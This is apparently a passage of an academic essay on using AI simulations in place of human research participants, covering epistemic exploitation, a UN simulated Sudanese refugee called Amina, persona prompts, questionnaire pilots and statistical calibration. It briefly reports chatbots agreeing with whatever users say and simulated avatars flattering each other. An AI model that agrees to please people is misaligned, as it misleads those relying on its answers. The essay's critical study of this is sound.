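Members of marginalised groups also do a great deal of explaining outside research. Berenstain (2016) calls it "epistemic exploitation" when privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about the oppression they face. In one of her examples, a white stranger touches a Black woman's hair and exclaims how soft it is. The woman objects, and the stranger leaves angrily. A white acquaintance then asks the woman why she was so rude to someone who was just being nice. She is tired and doesn't feel like explaining the history behind her objection, but if she refuses, he may see her as an "angry Black woman". Berenstain calls this a double bind because the woman loses something whether she explains or refuses.

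The explaining is unpaid, it takes energy from other things, and it often achieves nothing. In another of Berenstain's examples, a graduate student called Summer says sexism affected her department's fellowships. Dean, a male student, demands an explanation. She tells him known harassers sit on the committee and describes what some of them did to her. He answers that she misunderstood them and resents not getting a fellowship. Berenstain thinks Dean would have been more likely to believe the same account from another man.

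A chatbot could take over part of this work. The acquaintance could ask one why touching a stranger's hair might offend her, along with any naive follow-up questions, without anyone having to relive anything. Berenstain notes that the ideas needed for such explanations usually exist already and that privileged people have chosen not to use them. A chatbot removes most of the effort of looking them up. It can do this without posing as a Black woman, and naming Black women who have written on the subject would be much better than inventing a life story.

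Dean is a harder case. A chatbot can explain how bias enters a committee's decisions, but it has no information about what happened to Summer. He might also keep arguing until it agreed with him, since one fault researchers found in their simulated participants was that they agreed with everything. If he accepted from a chatbot what he had refused to accept from Summer, she wouldn't have to explain it again, but he would have trusted a machine's word over hers.

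Berenstain objects to people being compelled to explain, but not to their choosing to do so. Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, agrees that Berenstain has identified bad habits of inquiry, but argues that her account creates its own barriers, and defends a right of exit. Chatbots make it easier to leave such a conversation, because a person who declines to explain can refer the other person to a chatbot.

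Institutions could also use the convenience of stand-ins against the people they describe. An essay in Philosophie InDebate describes "epistemic extortion", in which institutions ask trans people to help with projects that will affect them and will go ahead whether or not they help. Refusing gives them little leverage, and it would give them even less if the institution could say it would simulate anyone who refused.

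Research interviews are usually voluntary, so most are not epistemic exploitation. But a refugee may hesitate to refuse an aid worker who seems to control the food supply, and her position then starts to resemble the double bind.

### Finding prejudice and forgotten objections

Kay and colleagues, who classified the epistemic injustices of generative AI, also propose using the technology to find them. Investigators would first ask members of a group which popular stories discredit them. They could then write prompts based on those stories and see whether a model repeats them, or use a model to search a large collection of text for passages with a similar meaning. Members of the group would judge whether the results were unjust, and how seriously. The search might show which websites spread such stories most, or whether a set of fact-checks repeats them.

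Kay and colleagues only outline this method, so nobody knows how well it would work. But it divides the work sensibly, because a model can go through more text than any group of volunteers, and the people the stories discredit decide what counts as an injustice.

Kay and colleagues also suggest that chatbots could help people who are isolated from others like them by offering other interpretations of an experience or finding similar stories that people have agreed to share. If Carmita Wood described the professor's behaviour to a chatbot today, it would almost certainly supply the words "sexual harassment". But it would not introduce her to the other women at Cornell, and Kay and colleagues accept that such conversations cannot replace a community. Their suggestion that simulating other people's experiences can build empathy is less convincing, since the students who simulated disabilities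 came away with more pity and a misplaced confidence that they understood.

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) sees a different use for the range of viewpoints that a model has absorbed. The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, race or sex. Nobody can forget these things. Neuman suggests that a language model approaches the problem from the opposite direction, because it has no class or race but has learned from the writing of many kinds of people. He calls this a "view from everywhere" but does not assume that it is fair. A model that sounds impartial may only be averaging its training text, repeating what educated English speakers tend to write, or using phrases that its tuning rewarded.

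Neuman thinks personas could help officials notice who would experience a policy differently and what they might object to, provided that researchers had first compared the personas with real people. He thinks a persona should reproduce how a group's members trade one interest against another and disagree among themselves, as well as their vocabulary and average opinions. Even then, he rejects personas as a substitute for participation. He calls such substitution "technocratic ventriloquism" and says a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community "by asking a model what that community would say".

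A group could benefit from the limited use that Neuman accepts. Suppose a transport company plans to announce platform changes only by loudspeaker, and nobody at the meeting is deaf. Someone asks a model whom the plan might harm, and the reply includes deaf passengers. This is useful even if the model describes deaf people's lives badly, because the staff can see the problem once they think of it, and a foolish suggestion would waste only a minute of their time. They don't need to tell the model to answer *as* a deaf passenger, which would make the reply more vivid but no more reliable.

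### Bad surveys and missing surveys

Stand-ins look better when the alternative is poor-quality data from people. In November 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 American adults through an online opt-in poll, which people join through advertisements and email lists, often for rewards. The poll included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that 10 per cent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9 per cent said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. Overall, 18 per cent failed at least one trap question.

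People who claimed to be Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to fail than people who said they were White. Mercer warns against concluding that Hispanic people answer carelessly. Insincere respondents tend to say they belong to certain groups, probably falsely in many cases, and some may do so to qualify for surveys of those groups. The "Hispanic" part of a cheap poll may therefore include many people who are not Hispanic. A company that checked its simulated Hispanic customers against such a poll could be comparing AI stand-ins with human ones.

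These faults are a reason to improve surveys before turning to simulated ones. Before any screening, 7 per cent of respondents answered yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things. After Pew removed everyone who had failed a trap question, the figure was 1 per cent. Bogus respondents are also rare in panels that recruit people offline by random sampling. A model is a serious alternative only when a researcher can't afford such a panel, or when none exists for the group being studied.

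In *Does the United Nations need agents?*, a working paper from the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, Albrecht (2025) argues that simulated answers may be better than no data where fighting or an epidemic makes interviews impossible. During the 2014 to 2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, interviews were dangerous and slow, and aid workers knew too little about how local communities dealt with illness.

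Albrecht also points to faults in ordinary humanitarian surveys. The interpreters are often untrained. Refugees may tell an aid worker whatever seems likely to bring help, and the people who join a group discussion may not be those who need aid most. He presents simulated refugees as an addition to in-person surveys, but also says they can replace older methods in high-risk situations.

A simulated refugee has many of these faults, because it depends on reports that agencies produced in this way. If interpreters softened what women said about the guards, the simulation will probably soften it too. An agency also usually has alternatives to a simulation. If it can't enter a district, it can often telephone a nurse there or talk to families who left yesterday. If it can't reach anyone, a simulated answer may be a reasonable first guess, but the agency then has no way to find out if the guess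 is wrong.

### Building Amina

Albrecht tested the idea on Amina, a simulated Sudanese refugee that the centre put online in 2025. The character is a middle-aged woman in Metche, an overcrowded camp in eastern Chad where most residents are Masalit people who fled the war in Darfur. A second avatar, Abdalla, represents a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that many refugees fled.

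HeyGen, a commercial service, provided the talking video figure, and OpenAI's language models provided its words. For each question, the system looked up relevant passages in a document library and added them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The library's contents were chosen by what Albrecht calls an "anthropologist agent", an AI program that can carry out a task without step-by-step instructions. It worked only with documents, gathering several dozen surveys, reports and articles about refugees and a similar amount of cultural material, including folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums.

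404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* quotes an avatar that answered, "I'm hanging in there, yeah." It described fleeing the town of Al Junaynah in June 2023 and trying to keep its children safe. 404 Media pointed out that the UN itself considers the dehumanisation of refugees a major problem, which makes an artificial refugee a questionable way to address it.

### Sixteen out of twenty

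Albrecht tested Amina's accuracy with 20 questions from four surveys that were not in the library. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer in the survey. Amina got 16 right, or 80 per cent. Albrecht calls the test preliminary and warns that the avatar may answer differently if asked again.

The score looks weaker after reading the working paper's appendix, which lists every question and reply. Twelve of the questions had yes-or-no answers. All four of Amina's mistakes were among these, so it got eight of the twelve right. A person who knew nothing about Chad and said yes to everything would have got ten. Some questions also overlapped, with two about whether most refugees were women and children, and three about food aid. Asked to choose from four dangers on the journey to Chad, Amina claimed to have met three, and Albrecht counted this as correct because one of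 them was the most common.

Some of the mistakes could have done harm. In one survey, 96.4 per cent of people had been vaccinated against measles, but Amina was unsure whether its own family had been and added that "vaccination opportunities are limited". That answer might have led an agency to repeat a campaign that had already succeeded. Amina also said it had gone to school, though 77 per cent of the women surveyed had not, and that its children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, though 54 per cent of households said theirs had not. Both errors gave the character's family more schooling than was typical in the surveys. One would expect such errors from a system built on text, because people who never went to school write very little of it.

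The remaining mistake is more understandable. Amina said it had not been diagnosed with anaemia but that many women and children were at risk. More than 80 per cent of the people surveyed had anaemia, but nutrition surveys usually detect it with a blood test, so a real woman might well have given the same answer.

Even a perfect score on this test would have shown little about how refugees differ from each other. In one survey, 58 per cent of people had borrowed money, so Amina's answer of yes was correct. But an agency planning a loan scheme also needs to know about the other 42 per cent. The survey had also reported the figure before anyone asked Amina.

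### Which benefits needed a simulated refugee?

Albrecht hopes Amina could help in several ways. Participants at a workshop in May 2025 suggested that Amina could also help aid workers examine their own assumptions before they meet refugees.

| Proposed use | Does it need a simulated refugee? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Learning quickly about conditions in a camp | No | Staff can search the same reports and see where each fact comes from |
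| Persuading donors to give priority to a group | No | Survey figures can show the need, and refugees can speak about it themselves |
| Preparing a questionnaire | Hardly | A model can point out a confusing question without playing anyone |
| Helping negotiators to practise | No | They need a simulated commander |
| Simulating a dialogue between refugees and combatants | Yes | Someone has to speak for each side, though the result proves little |
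| Letting aid workers test their assumptions | Yes | A trainee needs somebody who responds |

The use with donors is the most troubling because it treats a prediction as testimony. A donor who watches a woman in a video describe her hungry children will respond to her as a witness, even if a caption says she is artificial.

Albrecht tested the simulated dialogue by asking Amina what would make life better in the region and then passing each avatar's reply to the other. The avatars agreed on food, health care and schools. Amina told Abdalla to act on his words, and later that innocent people were suffering because of his actions. But it also said of him, "It's encouraging to see someone in his position advocating for these changes." Albrecht sees possible common ground in the conversation, but the avatars more likely got along because the same kind of polite assistant was playing both parts.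 No woman from Darfur had said anything encouraging about a commander of the force that drove her out, and a mediator who relied on the transcript could badly misjudge how the two sides would speak to each other.

Training is the best case for a simulated refugee. A new aid worker will ask clumsy questions about rape or dead relatives before she learns to ask better ones, and a simulation lets her make those mistakes without hurting anyone. Medical schools similarly hire actors to play patients. The simulation's answers must not give the trainee a false picture of refugees, but they don't have to be accurate predictions about the camp, because nobody is using them to decide where to send food. An agency could also pay refugees to train its staff, and some might welcome the work.

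### A right to reject the portrayal

Many people at the workshop disliked the idea itself. In a blog post about the project, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), Albrecht reports one participant's objection that "there are millions of refugees who can tell their stories as real human beings". Others feared that the avatars would "sanitize or downplay real human suffering" or reinforce the biases of staff who met them instead of refugees. Albrecht concedes that the technology might make information easier to get but also distance decision-makers from the lives it describes.

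Albrecht's main safeguard is to give refugees power over the portrayal. In the working paper, he recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review Amina and have the authority to approve it, modify it or even direct its development. He insists that this must be more than consultation, and that communities would need training and money to do it properly. In the blog post, published about two weeks later, he adds a right to reject how the system represents them. Amina was already answering questions from the public when he made these proposals.

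Such a right would partly answer the objection that a stand-in takes power away from the people it describes. Those people could correct the errors about schooling, remove the compliment to Abdalla, or decide that there should be no Amina. It would also change the avatar's status, since they would at least have agreed to any portrayal they approved.

It would be difficult to put into practice. Refugees from Darfur may disagree about the portrayal, and the organisations that an agency can reach most easily may be led by people with more schooling and better English than most residents of Metche. Reviewers also could not approve Amina once, as they would a film, because the system writes new answers every day. They would have to read samples of its answers, and read more after each change to the model or its library. If nobody pays for this skilled work, a tool meant to spare refugees from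 explaining themselves will add to the unpaid explaining they do.

An agency in regular contact with such organisations can also ask them directly about water, food and schools. Their review would still be worthwhile for a training tool, since one careful check could serve hundreds of trainees. But if the agency wants to know what the camp needs this month, it would be quicker to ask the reviewers.

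## When may AI supplement human participants?

Suppose an aid agency interviews forty residents of a refugee camp and also prompts an AI model to answer as 400 simulated residents. The real residents say their main problem is the unlit path to the water tap, while most of the simulated ones complain about the queue. If the agency lights the path, the model has only supplemented the interviews. If it dismisses the forty interviews as a small sample and shortens the queue, it has replaced the residents with the model, even though it interviewed them.

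AI therefore supplements human participants only if researchers still ask people from the group and let their answers overrule the model's. Residents can't overrule anything if the agency interviews them after signing the contract for a second tap, or interviews too few of them to change the plan. Which people researchers ask also matters. A survey that questions 980 sighted people and simulates 20 blind ones has replaced the blind participants, though it may supplement its sample of the public.

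### Grading uses by how identity bears on the answer

Wang and colleagues accept some uses of persona prompts. They judge each use by its reason for putting an identity in the prompt, and they distinguish four such reasons. They are strictest about contingent questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in the technology industry, because they think a person's social position determines the true answer. For relevant questions, such as political opinion, they think social position only bears on the answer. They accept models for some labelling tasks, for instance when labelling a dataset by hand would be too expensive. They find coverage uses the easiest to justify, because the aim is to add ideas to what people have said.

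This scale is convincing at both ends. If a woman says her office feels hostile to her, nobody has better evidence of how it feels, and a model's output is only a guess at her answer. But a designer who asks a model how a form might confuse people can discard the silly suggestions.

The case for letting AI supplement human labellers is weaker. Wang and colleagues base it partly on finding little misportrayal in labelling tasks, but they found little because the models' labels hardly changed with the persona. One of the messages in their experiment, about people who still want Jordan trainers when everyone else will have them, is in African American English and contains no swearing or racism. A model that misreads the dialect might label the message toxic, and a website that relied on such labels would delete harmless posts by Black users. Labelling such messages deserves a stricter grade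 than labelling traffic lights, because the right label depends on what the words mean to the people who use them, and mistakes harm those people.

Brainstorming can also be hard to grade. The experiment asked for possible harms from an app that lets people rent other people's personalities. A model can produce a long list, but a woman whose former partner has stalked her may see at once how he would use the app. Wang and colleagues accept that people in different social positions may foresee different harms, and say that researchers who need this range of answers should treat social position as relevant to the question. The model's list can still help, as long as nobody concludes that a harm missing from it is unlikely.

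Researchers should grade individual questions rather than whole studies, because a single questionnaire can need several grades. Wang and colleagues classify surveys about workplace harassment as "relevant" questions, but the questions within such a survey can differ. "Does your employer have a complaints procedure?" has the same answer for every employee. "Have you ever used it?" may depend partly on gender. "Was what happened to you harassment?" is close to the question that Carmita Wood and the women she met had to work out together.

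The grading also doesn't consider whether a model has the information it needs. Without a current report, a model can't answer whether a station's lift is working today, though the question seems safe to give it because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's identity. A wheelchair user who was there this morning could answer it. The grading also omits people's right to be asked. Even if the best position for a ramp is a matter of engineering, the people who will use it have a claim to be heard before it is built.

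### Names, randomness and star signs

Wang and colleagues tested three remedies for researchers who decide to use persona prompts anyway. To reduce misportrayal, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre". They used US Census data to pick two distinctive names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, avoiding the names of famous people. Mainly the Black names helped, and they reduced misportrayal without eliminating it, though with Llama 2 they did not help for Black men.

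This remedy can't help some of the people who most need it, because a name doesn't reveal that someone is blind or non-binary. Using distinctive names also leaves out members of a group who don't have them. A Black man may be called Michael Johnson rather than Darnell Pierre, and a model could infer very little about his race from that name.

To reduce flattening, Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program chooses among the model's next words. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 1.4, two words with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent would move to about 83 and 17 per cent.

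They tried GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4 it wrote phrases such as "potions cutramTes frequently sandwiched". Its answers contained as large a share of unusual words as people's did only at this setting, and they still varied less on the other three measures. The likely reason is that temperature changes the choice of every word, whereas researchers want more variety in opinions. If each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being nonsense, about four in five 200-word answers will contain no nonsense. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1 in 50, fewer than one in fifty answers will contain none.

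The most successful remedy was to stop using demographic labels when the aim is only to collect varied ideas. Wang and colleagues tested four models with several kinds of persona, including age groups, races, star signs, Myers-Briggs types, political leanings and short invented biographies. They used three personas of each kind and collected 33 answers from each. All four models could reach their widest coverage without personas based on race, gender, age or disability. Biographies usually gave the widest coverage, although they scored highly on one measure partly because the models repeated details from them. Prompts with no persona generally gave the least.

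This is a good reason to leave race out of such prompts. It also shows that the coverage score means little, because a model can't know how a Gemini would settle on a new planet. If star signs widen the range of answers as much as race does, the extra variety from a racial persona is no evidence that the model has drawn on anything Black people know.

### Testing the questions before people answer them

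A simulated participant may be more useful for finding faults in a questionnaire than for answering it. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that tests a draft study on 50 simulated participants. Each has a demographic profile and a short biography, which the system writes without reference to the study so that the biography doesn't give away the answers. The participants answer one question at a time, and the system saves the model's reasoning before each answer. Another model then searches this reasoning for signs that participants have understood a question differently or that the study has missed something. The researcher chooses which criticisms to accept, and the system revises the draft to address them.

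Hazra and colleagues argue that the simulated people don't have to be realistic, because a question that allows four incompatible readings is a bad question, whoever came up with the readings. One draft question asked how often people had encountered content made with AI. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" or "not sure" because they doubted they could recognise it, and others answered "often" because they thought they could. The question mixed up how much AI content people encountered with how well they could recognise it.

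Hazra and colleagues tested the system on a survey about AI-generated misinformation. For comparison, they paid six people $25 each to take the survey and criticise it, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find faults without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers scored every criticism from 0 to 3. The system's criticisms averaged 2.44, those from Claude alone 2.31 and the people's 1.53. The difference between the system and Claude alone was not statistically significant, but the system found 49 serious errors that Claude alone missed, and Claude alone found 11 that the system missed.

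The scorers had helped build the system, and the comparison covers only one survey. The system also used a newer version of Claude to write its criticisms, so the extra errors it found may not all be due to the simulation. The human pilot was weak too, since only two of the six people offered any criticism. A skilled interviewer who asked each of them to think aloud would probably have learned more.

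The best evidence comes from twelve researchers who tried the system on their own studies. One of them surveys women in Ethiopia about digital finance. She had drafted a question about whether "the wife" could use her husband's phone, although many of the women were widowed, had never married or headed their own households. The system suggested asking separately about owning and borrowing a phone, and recording whether the person who controlled it was a brother, son or nephew. It also flagged a question about whether "that phone" had an active SIM card, which came up even for women who had said they had no phone. Her team had already found similar problems in the field.

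Another researcher complained that the simulated Indians followed "a very 1980s archetype", but she still thought the criticisms were right. This supports the claim that an inaccurate simulation of people can still reveal flaws in a question. It also shows why nobody should use the same simulated people to answer the corrected questionnaire. The simulation could raise the possibility that a brother controls the phone, but only Ethiopian women can tell the researcher how often this is the case and what happens when they ask him for it.

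Testing hypotheses on models is riskier than testing wording. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a large attempt to repeat 156 published experiments with models. Depending on the model, it reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but it also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. On sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the success rate fell from 77 to 42 per cent. A researcher who uses a model to decide which ideas are worth testing will waste money on some wrong ideas, but people's answers can later correct those mistakes. If she drops a good idea because of the model's results, she never asks people about it, so their answers can't correct the mistake.

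A pilot on models can also displace people if it replaces the human pilot. Members of the group still answer the final questions, but they lose an early chance to say that the researcher has asked the wrong ones. Hazra and colleagues present their system as an addition to human pilots, and it works best in that role. Researchers can use a model to remove the obvious faults, then spend their time with people on the rest.

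### Correcting a model with people's answers

Researchers sometimes want a model's answers to count towards a study's result. They often show that the model matched people in one study and then trust it in similar ones. Hullman and colleagues explain why this can fail even when a model is usually right. In one simulation they cite, labels that were 90 per cent accurate led to an estimate that was off by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. Small errors can have this effect if they fall unevenly, for example if a model slightly overstates what one group gives to charity and slightly understates what another gives.

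Statistical calibration uses people's answers to measure and correct a model's error in a particular study. Suppose an agency has a register of 50,000 households in several camps and wants to know what share fetch water after dark. A model predicts each household's answer from the details in the register, and its predictions average 62 per cent. The agency then asks 200 households chosen at random. Half say yes, but the model had predicted 60 per cent for the same households. The agency therefore subtracts the 10-point difference from 62 and estimates that 52 per cent of all the households fetch water after dark.

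In symbols, if *f* is the model's prediction and *y* a household's real answer, the estimate is

mean of *f* over all 50,000 households + mean of (*y* − *f*) over the 200 households = 62 + (50 − 60) = 52.

The estimate is 52 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent that people actually gave, because the model predicted 60 per cent for the 200 households and 62 per cent for the whole register. This difference suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too few households of the kinds that go out after dark. Calibration uses the model only to adjust for that imbalance. If the model had predicted 90 per cent for the sample and 92 per cent for the register, the estimate would still have been 52 per cent.

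The adjustment helps only if the model's predictions rise and fall with people's real answers, and otherwise it adds noise. Some versions of the method therefore multiply the 2-point adjustment by a weight, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate would be 51 per cent, and with a weight of zero the agency would ignore the model. When there are many more predictions than interviews and the weight is right, *n* interviews give about the same precision as *n*/(1 − *r*²) interviews without the model, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and answers.

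| Correlation (*r*) | Where a model reached it | What 200 interviews become worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | The average for digital twins across 19 studies | About 208 |
| 0.59 | The best digital twins of people in a German household survey | About 307 |

In practice, gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which made the sample worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Another project started with 100 human answers to large social surveys and gained up to 14 per cent. For the agency, a 14 per cent gain would be like having 28 extra interviews. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human answers to measure a model's error would be just as happy using those answers alone. Often they would, though 28 extra interviews may be worth having if each one would otherwise require an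 interpreter and a day's travel.

Calibration meets the conditions for a supplement unusually well, because people's answers automatically take precedence over the model's. But the agency must choose the 200 households from the register at random, or in some other way it can adjust for, and the model must not have been trained on their answers. If the agency surveys only by telephone, it measures the model's error only for households with phones and may wrongly assume the error is the same for everyone else.

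### Eight households

Suppose 4 per cent of the households on the register include a wheelchair user. A random sample of 200 will contain about eight such households, so the correction will depend almost entirely on the other 192.

A correction that is right for the camps as a whole can then be wrong for wheelchair users' households. Suppose these are 4 per cent of households, and the model underestimates the share of them that go out after dark by 14 points but overestimates the share of other households by 11. On average, its estimates are 10 points too high (0.96 × 11 − 0.04 × 14 = 10). If it predicts 40 per cent for wheelchair users' households, the true figure is 54. Subtracting 10 points lowers the estimate to 30 per cent, further from the true figure than before.

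Models do make errors that differ between groups in this way. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 673 people how stimulating they found short videos, and had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni predict each person's ratings. Women gave higher ratings than men, but both models underestimated the difference. They also predicted higher ratings from younger people than from older people, though the two age groups gave similar ratings, so a single correction to the average could not fix both errors.

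The agency could calculate a separate correction from the eight households, but one different answer among them would move their figure by 12.5 points. If about half say yes, the margin of error is roughly 35 points either way, compared with 7 for the full sample. To learn as much about wheelchair users' households as about the camps as a whole, the agency would need to interview about 200 of them. It would have to draw 5,000 households at random to find that many, so it would do better to seek them out directly.

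A model can help the agency decide whom to seek out. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, suggest that simulated answers may show which groups deserve more attention in the human sample. If simulated wheelchair users give unusual or unstable answers, the agency has a reason to visit more real ones. Rothschild and colleagues consider it riskier to use a model to fill in groups that are sparse or missing in the human data. Even a perfect correction would cover only the question on the form. Wheelchair users who can't reach the tap at all would answer "no" when asked if they fetch water after dark, and the agency could mistake that for a sign that they are safe.

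### When the budget adjusts

Critics can agree that supplements are useful but object that they will turn into replacements. Suppose the agency's 200 interviews cost $10,000. The next year, a manager notices that the interviews' only effect was that the agency subtracted 10 points from the model's figure, and proposes subtracting 10 points again without the interviews. The new report will look just like the old one. If the agency has meanwhile put up lamps and many more households now go out after dark, the reported figure will still be about 52 per cent, unless something on the register has also changed.

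A large simulation also makes the interviews look less necessary than they are. In this example, the average of the 50,000 predictions was about 10 points too high, but the usual formula gives it a margin of error of less than half a point. A manager who trusts that margin may think that 200 interviews, with a margin of 7 points, add very little.

Rothschild and colleagues, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), say that online panels are still fairly cheap, but that some researchers may accept more error to save money once simulated answers cost less. They also think models are probably least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to reach. A manager looking for savings would therefore cut the interviews the agency most needs.

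There is some evidence that replacement is becoming normal. 50+1 (2026), a project that collects opinion polls, explained why it excludes "synthetic polls" after companies had released simulated results as polls. One release disclosed only in a note at the bottom that the company Aaru had questioned computer programs instead of people. But Aaru had been selling simulated political research since at least 2024, so this was not a case of a supplement gradually becoming a replacement, as critics predict. The survey company Qualtrics comes closer, since it began letting clients combine simulated and human answers in March 2026, but its announcement doesn't show whether those clients interviewed fewer people as a result.

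Pew is a counterexample. It built digital twins, found that they did badly, and kept surveying people. But Pew's reputation depends on its polls, and it had real answers to compare with the simulated ones. A company that sells quick advice to private clients has less reason to pay for that comparison, and its clients may never learn how well the simulated answers match real ones.

The objection therefore justifies protecting the human part of a study in advance, but not banning all supplements. Before an agency sees any simulated answers, it can decide how many members of each group it will interview and how far the model's answers can differ from theirs before it discards the model. It can also remeasure the correction each year. These promises cost money, and a new director can break them, but someone would at least have to cancel the interviews openly instead of letting them dwindle.

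### What the rules require

Most professional rules require researchers to disclose simulated answers, but say less about which people researchers must ask. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, defines participants in opinion research as human beings. The definition includes people who need a parent, guardian or other proxy to answer for them, but not digital twins or other simulated respondents. Researchers must identify AI-generated answers, explain how they produced them and report the number of human responses. They should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey".

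These rules would have stopped an AAPOR member from releasing a simulated poll as a poll, but the member could still sell the same figures under another name. The rules also would not immediately reveal the problem of the eight households. AAPOR requires researchers to publish the total number of human responses with the results, but they have to disclose the number behind each group's figure only if someone requests it, and then within 30 days. A reader would learn that the agency interviewed 200 households, but would have to think to ask how many included a wheelchair user.

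Some organisations go further. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is* that real people answer all of Pew's surveys and that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. Its researchers may use AI to sort people's written answers into categories, and they disclose this when it plays a meaningful part. In their grading, Wang and colleagues are also more willing to accept models for labelling than for opinions. Verian, a research company, holds that simulated samples cannot replace real responses in social research, especially when the results inform public policy. None of these rules gives the people described a say in how a model portrays them, such as the right of rejection that Albrecht proposed for Amina.

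Ethics boards have a different gap. They exist to protect people from being harmed by research, so they offer little guidance about people whom a researcher never contacts. In the United States, they review research on human subjects, defined in federal rules as living individuals whom a researcher interacts with or holds identifiable private information about. A study that uses only invented personas will usually fall outside this definition, but a digital twin built from someone's interview may fall within it, because the researcher holds that person's private information. Rothschild and colleagues argue that using AI increases researchers' duties to their human subjects, but those duties don't cover people who were never subjects.

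Political campaigns have received more detailed advice. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Greenwood (2026) allows that simulated respondents may offer some useful predictions, but considers them fundamentally different from human beings. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviews Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team drew up rules for parties that want to simulate focus groups. The team advises against simulation when a party wants to learn how voters make sense of politics, because it leaves out the silences and embarrassment that a moderator learns from.

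If a party only wants to test a message or a position, Novelli's team asks how risky the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Using simulated voters to brainstorm inside the party carries almost no risk, but using them to decide whether to join an alliance is far too risky. The simulations range from personas invented by a chatbot, which resemble real voters least, to digital twins, which resemble them most. The team prefers a simulated population between these two, one that matches the real population statistically without copying any individual, because twins raise legal problems and need more computing power.

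The grading by Wang and colleagues depends mainly on the kind of question, so risk is a useful addition. But the examples in Novelli's advice concern risks to the party. Suppose a party simulates the deaf voters in a district, concludes that they don't mind going without subtitles, and stops subtitling its videos. The party can reverse this decision next week and will lose few votes in the meantime, so the simulation looks safe to use, even though the deaf voters will have missed a week of the campaign.

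Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, tells Karpas that she worries about the wider effect. Politicians influence which issues the public thinks about, and if they take their idea of public opinion from AI and repeat it in speeches, some voters may adopt it. Pollsters who then interviewed those voters would get answers that matched the simulation. People's answers could still take precedence over the model's, but they would be less independent of it.
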